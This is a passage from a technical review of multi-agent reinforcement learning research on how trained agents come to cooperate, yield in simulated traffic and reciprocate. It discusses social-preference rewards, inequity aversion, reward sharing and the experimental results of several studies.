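Guo's altruistic agents, which had a 90-degree target, also left apples uneaten. In the open version of Harvest, 38 apples remained on the map and the return was 255. When every agent instead received the group's total reward, 24 apples remained and the return was 420. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may avoid picking apples to leave them for others, which lowers the harvest.

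McKee's team propose diversity as the remedy. The median agent in their mixed populations earned 27.8 in HarvestPatch, against 15.8 in the uniform ones, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up. But the uniform figures include the selfish and prosocial populations, which earned almost nothing in Clean Up. The best mixed populations also had a lower average angle than the altruistic ones, and there was no uniform population at 75 degrees to compare them with. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with a somewhat higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high (p = 0.03), but the same test showed no clear effect in Clean Up (p = 0.30). The benefit may therefore come largely from the agents being less than completely altruistic on average.

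Another of Guo's experiments supports this reading. Agents that were all alike passed on part of their rewards to one another, and the researchers varied the value of a co-player's point relative to an agent's own. In Clean Up, groups earned 1,780 when a co-player's point was worth half as much as an agent's own, but 970 when the two were worth the same (full sharing). Guo and colleagues think that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions earned a reward, and lets it benefit without contributing. The best level of sharing depends on the game, though. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, groups earned 505 with full sharing and 342 when a co-player's point was worth three-quarters as much as an agent's own.

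### Guilt, envy and fines

Inequity aversion can also produce cooperation. Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that the kind of penalty needed depends on the dilemma. In Clean Up, groups of five agents with "guilt", a penalty for earning more than others, reached a high return, and two of the five did large amounts of cleaning. "Envy", a penalty for earning less, didn't have this benefit. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped a little, but envy helped far more, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

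The researchers attribute the difference to how reliably an agent can reduce the gap. In Clean Up, a guilty agent can reduce it by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others to eat. In Harvest, holding back affects the gap less predictably, because the effect depends on how the nearby apples are arranged.

An envious agent punishes whoever is ahead by fining them. In Harvest, that tends to be an agent that is taking too much. The fine comes while the agent is overharvesting, so it learns to avoid doing that. In Clean Up, a fine can make staying in the orchard less attractive, but it doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

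Both penalties lost their benefits when Hughes's team delivered them late. A prompt penalty gives an agent a warning it can learn from, long before any shortage.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt only works if nearly every agent in the group is guilty. A single envious agent can be enough, but the groups in Harvest lost a large part of what they had gathered to fines.

Fining is a doubtful example of help. The agent loses a point and may leave more apples for everyone else, but the envy that motivates fining can also be purely destructive. Hughes's team tested this in a two-player game called Take apples, where one player starts with half as many apples as the other and can press a button that removes all the other's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. They are rewarded for reducing the lead of whoever is ahead, which happens to protect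 the apple stock in Harvest.

Later work supports the finding that guilt or fairness alone does little for Harvest. When Wei and colleagues trained groups of five on the game, moderately strengthening or weakening the fairness part of their formula had no significant effect. In pairs, putting more weight on the partner's return prevented the fall in harvests that more selfish agents suffered during training. Wei's agents also tended not to punish free riders, so they achieved restraint differently from the envious agents of 2018.

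The benefits of envy have been harder to reproduce. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of seven inequity-averse agents in their version of Harvest. The groups finished with an average total of −1,935, and only fines can produce a negative total in this game. Results varied enormously between runs, and the group size and learning method differed from those of 2018, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that envious agents may end up fighting rather than policing the harvest.

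### Agents that estimate how others are doing

During training, each agent receives everyone's observations and actions but only its own reward. Mohamed's team call their method "self-referenced social preferences" because each agent estimates the others' rewards by applying a model of its own reward to their experiences.

An agent that spends all its time cleaning no longer eats apples, and its model might stop associating apples with reward. To prevent this, each agent stores its own past rewarded moments and keeps training the model on them.

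Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. The first method substitutes them for the true rewards in an ordinary social-preference reward. The second leaves the reward unchanged but alters how the agent learns from it. Normally, an agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if things then go better than expected for itself. With the second method, it also considers whether things went better than expected for the others, which it estimates with its own model.

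The team tuned each method on a few training runs and then tested it on eight new ones. The table shows some of the main results. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average outcome but ignore how evenly it is shared.

| Agents | Escape Room (5 agents): total | Clean Up (5 agents): total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest (7 agents): total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
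| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates used in learning | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

With five agents, three must pull the lever in Escape Room, so the best possible total is 17, which is two exits worth 10 each minus three points for pulling the lever. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever reliably. Agents using estimates can learn to do so, because they know from their own exits that reaching the open door is worth 10, so they recognise the benefit to others.

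In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents in the last row used the forward-looking estimates, which fail when agents see only a small area around themselves. Benevolent agents that used estimates in learning kept cooperating even when their view was limited in this way.

The exception was Harvest (Commons Harvest in the paper), where benevolent agents produced far more with true rewards than with estimates. The researchers attribute this partly to the fines, which are so large that they dominate what the reward model learns. But one agent ate about 560 of the 657 apples eaten. The other six averaged about 16 each, fewer than the average of 30 for agents in the selfish groups.

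The estimates' apparent success in Harvest is also uncertain. The control agents, whose own reward the researchers had only rescaled, collected 302 apples in total, and the poorest of them had 31. The benevolent agents using estimates collected 416, but the uncertainty ranges of the two totals overlap.

### Who bears the cost

Groups of benevolent agents given the true rewards were the most productive in Clean Up, but their poorest member earned nothing at other group sizes too. In groups of three, the agents' average returns from richest to poorest were 585, 425 and 0. In groups of seven, five agents earned between 401 and 568, and the other two earned nothing. With five agents, the poorest agent's return levelled off within the first two million of five million training steps and never recovered.

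Agents with benevolent preferences have little reason to change this arrangement. An apple adds the same amount to the group's total whoever eats it, and an agent that has become good at cleaning would produce less while it learned to do something else. McKee's altruists also divided into roles, but most of them served and a few collected, whereas in Mohamed's Clean Up groups one or two agents did nearly all the cleaning and most ate.

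Using estimates was not enough to spread the work evenly. When Mohamed and colleagues put the estimates into a benevolent reward, the groups still divided into eaters and cleaners. Using the estimates in the learning step raised the poorest agent's return to 83, but the two poorest agents still did 89 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents with forward-looking estimates shared the work much more evenly. Their two poorest members did 51 per cent of the cleaning, where an equal share would be 40 per cent, and the group produced only about 12 per cent less than the most productive group.

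Escape Room makes sharing harder because someone has to take a loss in every episode. Groups that solved it settled into having the same three agents always take the loss while the same two always left. To change this, Mohamed's team gave each agent a running record of what it estimated everyone had earned over past episodes. An agent that had been ahead of the others then got less reward from further gains.

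Inequity-averse agents shared the lever role in all eight runs with the ledger and in none without it. Even the poorest agent gained 1.3 points per episode on average. However, the total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was and did not learn to take turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three of them pull 18 per cent of the time, which is what the researchers observed. Letting agents see their own standing, or giving them all the same accurate ledger, made little difference.

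### Help for the group and help for an individual

Most of this help is not directed at anyone in particular. Apples that grow after an agent cleans the river go to whoever reaches them first, and the open door in Escape Room benefits whoever is standing there. Mohamed's team ran a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1. The group would have gained if those two had eaten more, but they ate about as many apples as the others, even when all the agents knew the true rewards. The researchers had tuned the agents for equal rewards, so other settings might have changed the result.

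In smaller experiments, agents helped a particular individual. Hughes and colleagues tested this in two-player games where one player starts with more apples and can press a button to benefit the other. In Give apples, the button adds apples to the other player's side without any loss to the first player. In Dictate apples, it sends over all the apples the first player has not yet eaten. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones in both games, even though doing so in Dictate apples could only reduce their own return. In the reward-sharing experiment by Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, an agent pushed its slowed partner to the partner's landmark.

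Need is more explicit in food-sharing experiments based on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an agent is rewarded for keeping its own energy at a healthy level and can give food to a partner that has no other source. The agent shared only when its partner's state also affected its own, and not when it could merely see that the partner was hungry. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the same kind of set-up to look for the simplest conditions that lead to sharing.

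Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, extended the idea to a corridor where the agent had to fetch food, carry it to its partner and hand it over. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal removed the coupling or shuffled the partner's signal, which shows that its help depended on that particular partner's condition. When the agents used up energy faster, the coupling no longer guaranteed that the agent would rescue its partner. Because this agent plans its actions instead of learning a policy, the result does not show that training would produce the same behaviour.

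## Do trained agents learn to yield, and do they need a social preference to do so?

Simulated cars trained by reinforcement learning do learn to wait for one another, even when each car earns reward only for its own journey. Waiting at a junction can benefit a car more directly than cleaning the river benefits an agent in Clean Up, because the car avoids a crash that would greatly reduce its reward.

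### Why one car has to wait

Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. A car earns 2 points for crossing first, 1 for crossing second and 0 for staying put. If both drive on, they crash and each loses 10.

| | The other car goes | The other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −10 | 2 |
| This car waits | 1 | 0 |

A selfish car does better by waiting if the other car goes, and by going if the other waits, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best selfish choice is the same whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. It has two stable outcomes, each with one car going and one waiting, so the problem is to settle which car waits.

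If the other car goes with probability p, going is worth 2 − 12p on average and waiting is worth p, so waiting is better once p exceeds 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Even a car with no concern for others should therefore give way to one that is moderately likely to go.

Concern for others lowers this threshold, to about 12 per cent at 45 degrees and 8 per cent at 90 degrees under the weighted SVO sum. But it doesn't determine which of two equally considerate cars should go. If nothing distinguishes the cars and they choose independently, the only stable policy they can share is for each to go with a probability equal to the threshold. Two selfish cars would then both wait 72 per cent of the time, and two completely altruistic cars 85 per cent.

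The cars can avoid this if they both see a cue, such as which arrived first, and treat it the same way. Their behaviour is then a convention. The agents that shared the lever role in Escape Room had no such cue.

### Coordinated Policy Optimization

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, rewarded simulated cars partly for how well nearby cars did and let training determine how much this counted. They tested the method, CoPO, in five road scenes: a roundabout and a tollgate with 40 cars each, an intersection with 30 cars and no traffic lights, a bottleneck with 20 cars and a parking lot with 10.

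All the cars share one policy network. Each car earns reward for progress towards its destination, with a further reward or penalty when its trip ends. A crash ends the trip, and the wreck blocks the road for two seconds.

The method first calculates a neighbourhood reward for each car, the average reward of the cars within 10 metres. This group changes as the cars move. The method then combines the neighbourhood reward with the car's own reward, using the weighted SVO sum.

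Each car draws its angle from a bell curve when it enters the road. The curve is centred on 0 degrees at the start of training, so the average car initially gives no weight to its neighbours' interests.

An outer loop then adjusts the centre and width of the curve. After each round of driving, the algorithm updates the policy to increase the mixed reward. It also estimates how a slightly different angle would have changed that update, and whether the change would have raised the average reward of all the cars on the road. At 0 degrees, the angle rises if the policy change that would help a car's neighbours broadly agrees with the one that would help everyone. In the experiments, the average angle rose gradually, at a different speed in each scene, while the spread narrowed.

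Peng's team measured success as the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, and trained each version eight times.

| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| CoPO with angles kept around zero | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
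| Neighbours' reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average reward of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CoPO did best in every scene. Its lead over independent learners, which trained only on their own reward, was largest at the intersection, where the other methods produced gridlock in the middle of the junction. At the roundabout the lead was 3 points, about as large as the variation between training runs.

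The version with angles kept around zero is a useful control because its cars have almost the same reward as the independent learners. The two still differ in success by almost 10 points at the intersection and 22 at the tollgate, so something in the method other than concern for neighbours must also affect success. Tuning the angle improved on this control in all five scenes, by between 6 and 26 points. At the intersection it added about 9 points, roughly half of the 18.5-point lead over independent learners.

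Training on the average reward of all cars failed completely. The researchers prove that the group's total would be highest if every car fully achieved this goal, but they argue that a car cannot learn how its own driving affects the average. With 40 cars, its own progress makes up only one-fortieth of the reward it receives. Guo and colleagues gave a similar reason for the poor results of full reward sharing in Clean Up.

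### Do these cars yield?

Peng and colleagues describe yielding as one of the social behaviours that emerged, but their evidence is a set of selected trajectories. They plotted the paths of cars over short stretches of driving and marked the cars that appeared to be giving way. In one example, two orange cars wait for a pink one, and in another, a green car brakes suddenly for a yellow one.

These pictures show that such events happened, but not how often, or whether CoPO cars yielded more than independent learners did. Finding out would have required counting yields by both kinds of car. The higher success rate at the intersection could reflect more yielding, but cars that approach more slowly or keep further apart would also crash less.

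The same reward also produced cutting in, where a car rushes into another's path to get ahead. In one plotted case, a green car cuts in and a blue car yields. In another, neither yields and they crash. Cars sometimes yield because another car has cut in, and braking for that reason doesn't require any concern for the other car.

The team's explanation of yielding doesn't require concern for others either. They write that stopping is worse for a car in the short term but improves its long-term reward, because a crash would end its trip. The same reasoning applies to a car at 0 degrees, which values only its own reward.

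The researchers also tested whether the cars succeeded only among copies of themselves. When they replaced half the cars at the intersection with cars following fixed rules, CoPO's success rate barely changed, at 78.0 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for independent learners. The behaviour the cars had learned there therefore also worked with cars unlike themselves. In the parking lot, however, replacing three-quarters of the cars reduced CoPO's success rate to 38.5 per cent, below the independent learners' 49.7 per cent.

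### Road rules without concern for others

A year earlier, Pal, Philion and colleagues had trained cars whose reward contained no term for how other cars fared (*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, 2020). A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for its first collision or for leaving the road, which ended its trip. Small penalties encouraged it to drive smoothly and arrive quickly. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which the researchers could make less reliable by deleting some of its readings.

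They reported seven behaviours that resemble human driving:

| Behaviour | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at traffic signals | Acceleration for each signal and distance from the junction; share of cars in the junction that had entered on green | Fewer violations with more cars or noisier sensors |
| Keeping to lanes | Sideways position on the road | Eight cars formed two lanes on the right-hand side |
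| Respecting right of way | How often cars left the junction in the order they arrived | 85.25 per cent of the time |
| Signalling | Statistical link between a car's one-bit message to the car behind and its own movement | Stronger with noisier sensors |
| Forming fast lanes | Sideways position of faster and slower cars on a highway | Faster cars on the right, slower ones on the left |
| Keeping a safe distance | Gap to the car ahead, compared with the distance needed to slow to its speed | 98.45 per cent of cars kept it |
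| Slowing near a crosswalk | Speed and distance from pedestrians, compared with stopping distance | Most cars could have stopped in time |

Only the results on signals and right of way directly concern yielding. The right-of-way figure may overstate how often the cars yield, because two cars driving at the same speed along equally long paths leave in the order they arrived even if neither holds back. But the rate rose during training, so the cars learned something that made this order more common.

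The signals are better evidence because a car observed each one as a number with no built-in meaning, and the reward contained no penalty for ignoring it. After training, the researchers had to watch each group of cars to work out which number it treated as red. The cars had turned an arbitrary number into the kind of shared cue that the two cars on the bridge lack. A car driving alone didn't need the signals and didn't follow them. Cars with sensors good enough to see whether the junction was clear relied on them less.

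These drivers are selfish in a slightly different way from a person who cares only about getting home. Each car's reward covered only its own trip, but Pal and colleagues say training aimed to maximize the total return for all cars. Every car also used the same network, so if the network learns to push in, each car meets others that push in. Selfish drivers trained separately might settle into a different pattern, in which some usually push ahead and others usually wait.

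Together with CoPO, these results suggest that the risk of a crash is enough to teach cars to wait, provided they train among other cars that pose this risk. Adding concern for neighbours can reduce failures in dense traffic. It is unclear whether it does so by making cars yield more often, because neither team counted yields while varying that concern.

### Newer self-play drivers and robots

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) supports the view that yielding doesn't need a social preference. The cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a reward that covered each car's own progress, collisions, comfort and obedience to red lights. The reward had no term for other drivers and no penalty for crossing a stop line.

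The cars often failed to stop at stop signs in a standard driving test. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The car yielded in nearly two-thirds of the recordings in which there was someone to yield to. Its overall rate was probably higher, because a car that stops correctly at the line commits no violation and so isn't in the sample. The recordings suggest that the cars had learned to avoid conflicts with other vehicles without learning the traffic rule about where to stop.

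The cars also sometimes failed to settle who should go next. One would try to pass the vehicle in front of it while another car was coming towards it. Both braked in time to avoid a crash, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff.

*Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in four-legged robots, with up to 512 in simulation and six in the real world. Each robot had its own goal and a forward-facing depth camera, and couldn't communicate with the others. The training objective had no terms for turn-taking or group success. But the robots paused in open areas before narrow passages, which left room for others to come through. When a gap was wide enough for only one robot, they took turns.

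The researchers also report that robots meeting head-on both moved aside to the right. As this report uses the terms, that is a passing convention rather than yielding, because neither robot gives up its turn. Robots that had trained alone moved through crowds in a less orderly way and reached their goals less often, so practice with others mattered. Zhang and colleagues give examples of the pausing and passing but don't count how often they occurred. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also links self-play in driving to shared conventions among the agents.

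### When only the other car would crash

A driver on the bridge has a selfish reason to wait, because a crash would harm them too. On a highway, a driver may be able to block someone from merging without suffering any harm. If so, and if letting the other car in means slowing down, a selfish driver should refuse. Yielding is then a form of helping, and the driver needs a reason to do it beyond their own trip.

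Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) studied such a case in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*. A car on a ramp had to join a line of autonomous cars and simulated human drivers. If nobody made room, it hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. A simulated human driver failed to merge in most episodes when the autonomous cars were selfish, and also when their social reward covered other autonomous cars but not human drivers.

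When their reward included both groups, failures fell to 12.2 per cent. In one illustrated episode, a car slowed down, moved left to open a gap, and returned to the right after the other car had merged. But when only the car in the key position had the social reward, 74.4 per cent of merges failed.

These experiments show that social rewards can produce yielding where selfish rewards don't, but the designers came close to specifying that result. The social part of the reward included a bonus for a successful merge, which Toghi's team say dominated training. The cars learned how to make room, but the bonus gave them the goal of getting the other car onto the highway. The autonomous cars still travelled further on average than in the selfish condition.

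### How much consideration is useful

The researchers also varied the SVO angle and found the fewest crashes and failed merges between complete selfishness and complete altruism. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for a single learning car turning left at an intersection without signals. They trained the car at SVO angles from 0 to 90 degrees, in steps of 15. The other cars followed fixed rules with aggressive, moderate or conservative settings.

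In the paper's selected examples, the car at 0 degrees pushed into the junction, competing with two others. At 15 degrees it went ahead of a conservative driver but gave way to an aggressive one. At 60 degrees it waited a long time for a cautious driver in light traffic. At 75 degrees it stopped and held up the cars in its lane. Training above 60 degrees did not converge on a usable policy.

The behaviour at 15 degrees looks sensible, but it doesn't show greater consideration towards the aggressive driver. On the bridge, too, a car does better to wait when the other is likely to go, whatever its angle. Nor is more waiting always more yielding, as the stationary car at 75 degrees shows, because waiting gives up priority only if another car can use it. Liu and colleagues also compare average rewards at different angles, but the reward formula changes with the angle, so those averages can't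 show which car drove best.

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained a car to join a highway and tested it on 100 merges at each of three social preference settings, from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 degrees (altruistic). At least one driver had to brake hard in 9 merges at 0 degrees, 2 at 45 degrees and 7 at 90 degrees. With numbers this small, the difference between 2 and 7 could easily be chance. The selfish car tended to pull out in front of faster traffic, while the altruistic car often merged badly relative to the car ahead and then had to brake itself. The study gives one example of the car letting another go first, but no count of how often this happened.

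Hard braking also depends on more than yielding, since a car could avoid it by choosing a larger gap, without anyone giving up priority. Poots built the other drivers' assumed preferences for large gaps and matching speeds into the reward, so a smoother merge partly reflects those assumptions.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single SVO scale treats a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety including their own, like a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own. This makes a social weight harder to interpret, because the two could behave very differently on the bridge, where only the selfish driver has a strong reason to wait.

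*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) examines how cars choose routes through a road network. A reward term based on the delay each car imposed on others improved traffic overall and benefited the autonomous cars themselves. It sped up learning without changing which outcomes were stable. A social weight might similarly help cars at a junction learn who goes first. To separate that effect from a greater willingness to give way, researchers would need to count yields at several settings of this weight throughout training, and none of these driving studies did so.

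## Do trained agents learn to reciprocate?

Many people will contribute to a common fund if others contribute too. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, had 44 participants play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each person stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. Giving nothing earned a player the most money whatever the others did, but about half the participants gave more as the others' average rose. About a third gave nothing, however much the others gave.

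Researchers disagree about why people reciprocate. Whatever the reason, reciprocity requires more than yielding at a junction. A car can yield by predicting what another car will do next, but an agent that reciprocates has to respond to how its partner has already behaved.

### Tit-for-tat

The best-known rule for reciprocating is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won the tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists the four properties that Axelrod thought explained its success. Tit-for-tat is nice, because it starts by cooperating, and clear, because a partner can easily understand it and adapt. It is provocable, because it retaliates against defection, and forgiving,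 because it cooperates again once the partner does.

Tit-for-tat can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, a partner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. A partner that always cooperates gets 2 points every round, which has a higher discounted total if the discount factor γ is above 1/2.

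A fixed concern for others has no such effect on the partner. An agent at 30 degrees on the weighted SVO sum cooperates with everybody, so a selfish partner loses nothing by defecting. The inequity-averse agent does better, since it can cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested an unconditional cooperator that chose actions that were good for itself and, by its own estimate, for its partner. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, it averaged 0.7 points against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7.

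Self-interest does not reliably lead to tit-for-tat either. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome for selfish learners that remember only the previous round. To see why in the example, suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects once. If the victim retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1 point each per round (4 in one, −2 in the next). If the victim forgives, both go back to earning 2 per round. A patient victim therefore learns to forgive, but a player that always forgives is an unconditional cooperator, which its partner can exploit.

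The rule that Geng and colleagues found to be robust is called win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if their choices differed. It is stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. In the example, c is 2 and b is 4, so γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If b were 6, γ would only have to exceed 1/2. Win-stay, lose-shift also retaliates less than tit-for-tat, since it cooperates every other round against a partner that always defects.

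### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner

Eccles and colleagues made reciprocity a goal of training. Each of their groups contained one "innovator", a selfish learner, and one or more "imitators". An imitator received its environment reward and a penalty for treating others better or worse than the innovator did:

r_match = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N is a running total of an agent's "niceness" in which older actions count for less. The faster older actions fade, the sooner an imitator forgives. Because the difference is squared, an imitator is penalised equally for being nicer or less nice than the innovator by the same amount.

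In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand for each game. In Clean Up, for example, an agent scored 1 each time it removed waste. In the other version, a neural network learned to estimate the niceness of each action:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the future reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the future reward the imitator can expect once the innovator has taken action a in that situation. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much the action helps or harms the imitator. The network learned both from the innovator's situations and actions and the imitator's rewards.

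The imitator scored its own behaviour by putting its situations and actions through the same network, as if the innovator had been in its place. This only works if the two agents have the same actions and payoffs. The scores are also unreliable for actions the innovator rarely takes, so the team added a term that discouraged the imitator from taking them.

They tested both versions in Coins, where two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The network learned which action does harm without being given labels. After training, it gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about zero to taking one's own.

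In both versions, an innovator and an imitator earned more in total than two selfish agents, and more of the coins went to the player of the matching colour. An earlier method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had done better in this game, with almost perfect cooperation. It trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy in advance, then switched between them depending on what the partner did. Eccles and colleagues think it succeeded because its responses were clearer, so the partner could more easily learn that defecting wouldn't benefit it.

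In Clean Up and Harvest, one innovator trained with four imitators. In Clean Up, these groups removed far more waste and earned far more than selfish groups, and their members shared the cleaning fairly evenly. In an episode the researchers describe as representative, the innovator occasionally went to the river and several imitators then joined it. A selfish agent has a good reason to clean if this leads others to clean too.

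Groups in Harvest at first stripped the apples earlier and earlier in each episode, as selfish groups do, but then recovered. Groups with the hand-written measure of niceness recovered sooner and harvested more sustainably than groups that had to learn one.

To test whether innovators would keep cleaning without imitators, the researchers made several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean and let them continue training together. Cleaning and returns soon fell, so the innovator's cooperation had depended on partners that responded to it.

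The evidence that the imitators were responding to the innovator's conduct is less direct. The team trained a separate model to predict every agent's next action from recordings of Clean Up, and measured how much each agent influenced the predictions for the others. The innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written measure and 0.35 with the learned one, which is only a little above the 0.27 between selfish agents. An imitator could also produce a high score by heading for the river whenever it sees another agent go, whatever that agent did earlier.

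In 2026, Morri and colleagues returned to switching between two policies, but trained both during play. Their agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the total passes a threshold, the agent acts against the partner for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner facing this agent learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 points per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners.

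Switching helped less in a small two-player version of Clean Up. A selfish learner and its partner had a combined return of 16 when the partner was the switching agent, 18 when it was the unconditional cooperator and 14 when it was another selfish learner. These differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that retaliation helps little when the players' main difficulty is coordinating their work.

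### Reward sharing that changes every episode

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared rewards. The amount they shared changed every episode, and they were unsure what it was. They received no reward for matching a partner's behaviour. Baker then tested them in the original game, where they shared no rewards.

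A table of weights determines the sharing. In an episode with two agents, A and B, it might look like this:

| | Weight on A's points | Weight on B's points |
|---|---|---|
| A's training reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's training reward | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row adds up to 1. Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the example above, so an agent that cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4. Once rewards are shared, A loses 1.6 and gains 0.8 by cooperating, so in a single round it does better to defect. B loses 1.2 and gains 1.6, so it does better to cooperate. An agent therefore meets some partners who have a reason to cooperate and others who have a reason to defect. Before drawing the weights, the program randomly divides the agents into teams of one or more, and only teammates share rewards.

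Each agent sees the weights with random errors added. The typical size of the error is drawn separately for each agent and each weight, up to a maximum that Baker varied, and the agent is given this typical size. So in some episodes B has enough information to tell that the two are teammates and A does not. B's behaviour is then useful to A, because a partner that cooperates is more likely to be a teammate. Baker hypothesised that this would teach agents to follow their partner's lead.

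During training, each episode had a one-in-ten chance of ending after any round. In the tests, the agents played ten rounds with no sharing and no errors. Agents trained selfishly always defected against each other, while those trained with Baker's method learned to cooperate, and did so sooner when training allowed larger errors.

These agents might simply have become unconditional cooperators, so Baker also had them play a partner that always defects and one that always cooperates. The agents defected more often against the defector. However, Baker used a low threshold in one set of experiments, where a policy counted as reciprocal if it defected just one more time in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator.

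Further experiments support the idea that it matters whether the two agents know different things. When both saw the same weights with the same errors, they ended up always defecting. When their errors differed but were equally large on average, they cooperated with each other but often also cooperated with a partner that kept defecting. Reciprocity was also much less stable without occasional games against earlier versions of the policy. It never appeared when teammates shared rewards almost equally and knew they did.

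### Judging a partner by its treatment of others

Baker tested indirect reciprocity with groups of three. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and all three could see the moves. In the hold-out test, the trained agent only watched until the last round, when it played against a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected with the third agent. It defected more often against the defector. Agents trained selfishly or without uncertainty never learned to make this distinction.

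The other test required an agent to keep track of two reputations. It first played a few rounds with another trained agent to build trust. This partner then played against an agent that always defected, and finally the tested agent played against both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the defector. It did cooperate more with the earlier partner, by up to 60 per cent in some training runs, but was far from perfect. Even this required both uncertainty and frequent play against old versions during training.

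One possible difficulty is that the earlier partner may have defected against the defector. The observer then sees two agents defect and has to treat only one of them as untrustworthy.

### Forming teams

In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents learned to sit out and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs, most of which lasted nearly the whole episode.

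In Oasis, a more complex game with simulated physics, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two, and they can attack one another. With enough uncertainty in training, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had joined forces to keep it away from the food. Agents that Baker assigned to fixed teams controlled the food more reliably, so the learned alliances could have been more effective.

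Staying with a partner in these games is not necessarily reciprocity, since each agent could have settled into choosing the other, as in a convention. In Oasis, the two allies exclude the third agent by cooperating with each other.

### How much was built in?

An imitator reciprocates because its reward falls when it doesn't, but it still has to discover which actions help or harm others and how to carry them out. Baker's agents had no reward for returning good or bad treatment, and in the tests they had no stake in their partner's points, so their reciprocity is closer to a discovery. However, Baker designed the training so that a partner's behaviour was worth paying attention to, and several of the design choices turned out to be necessary.

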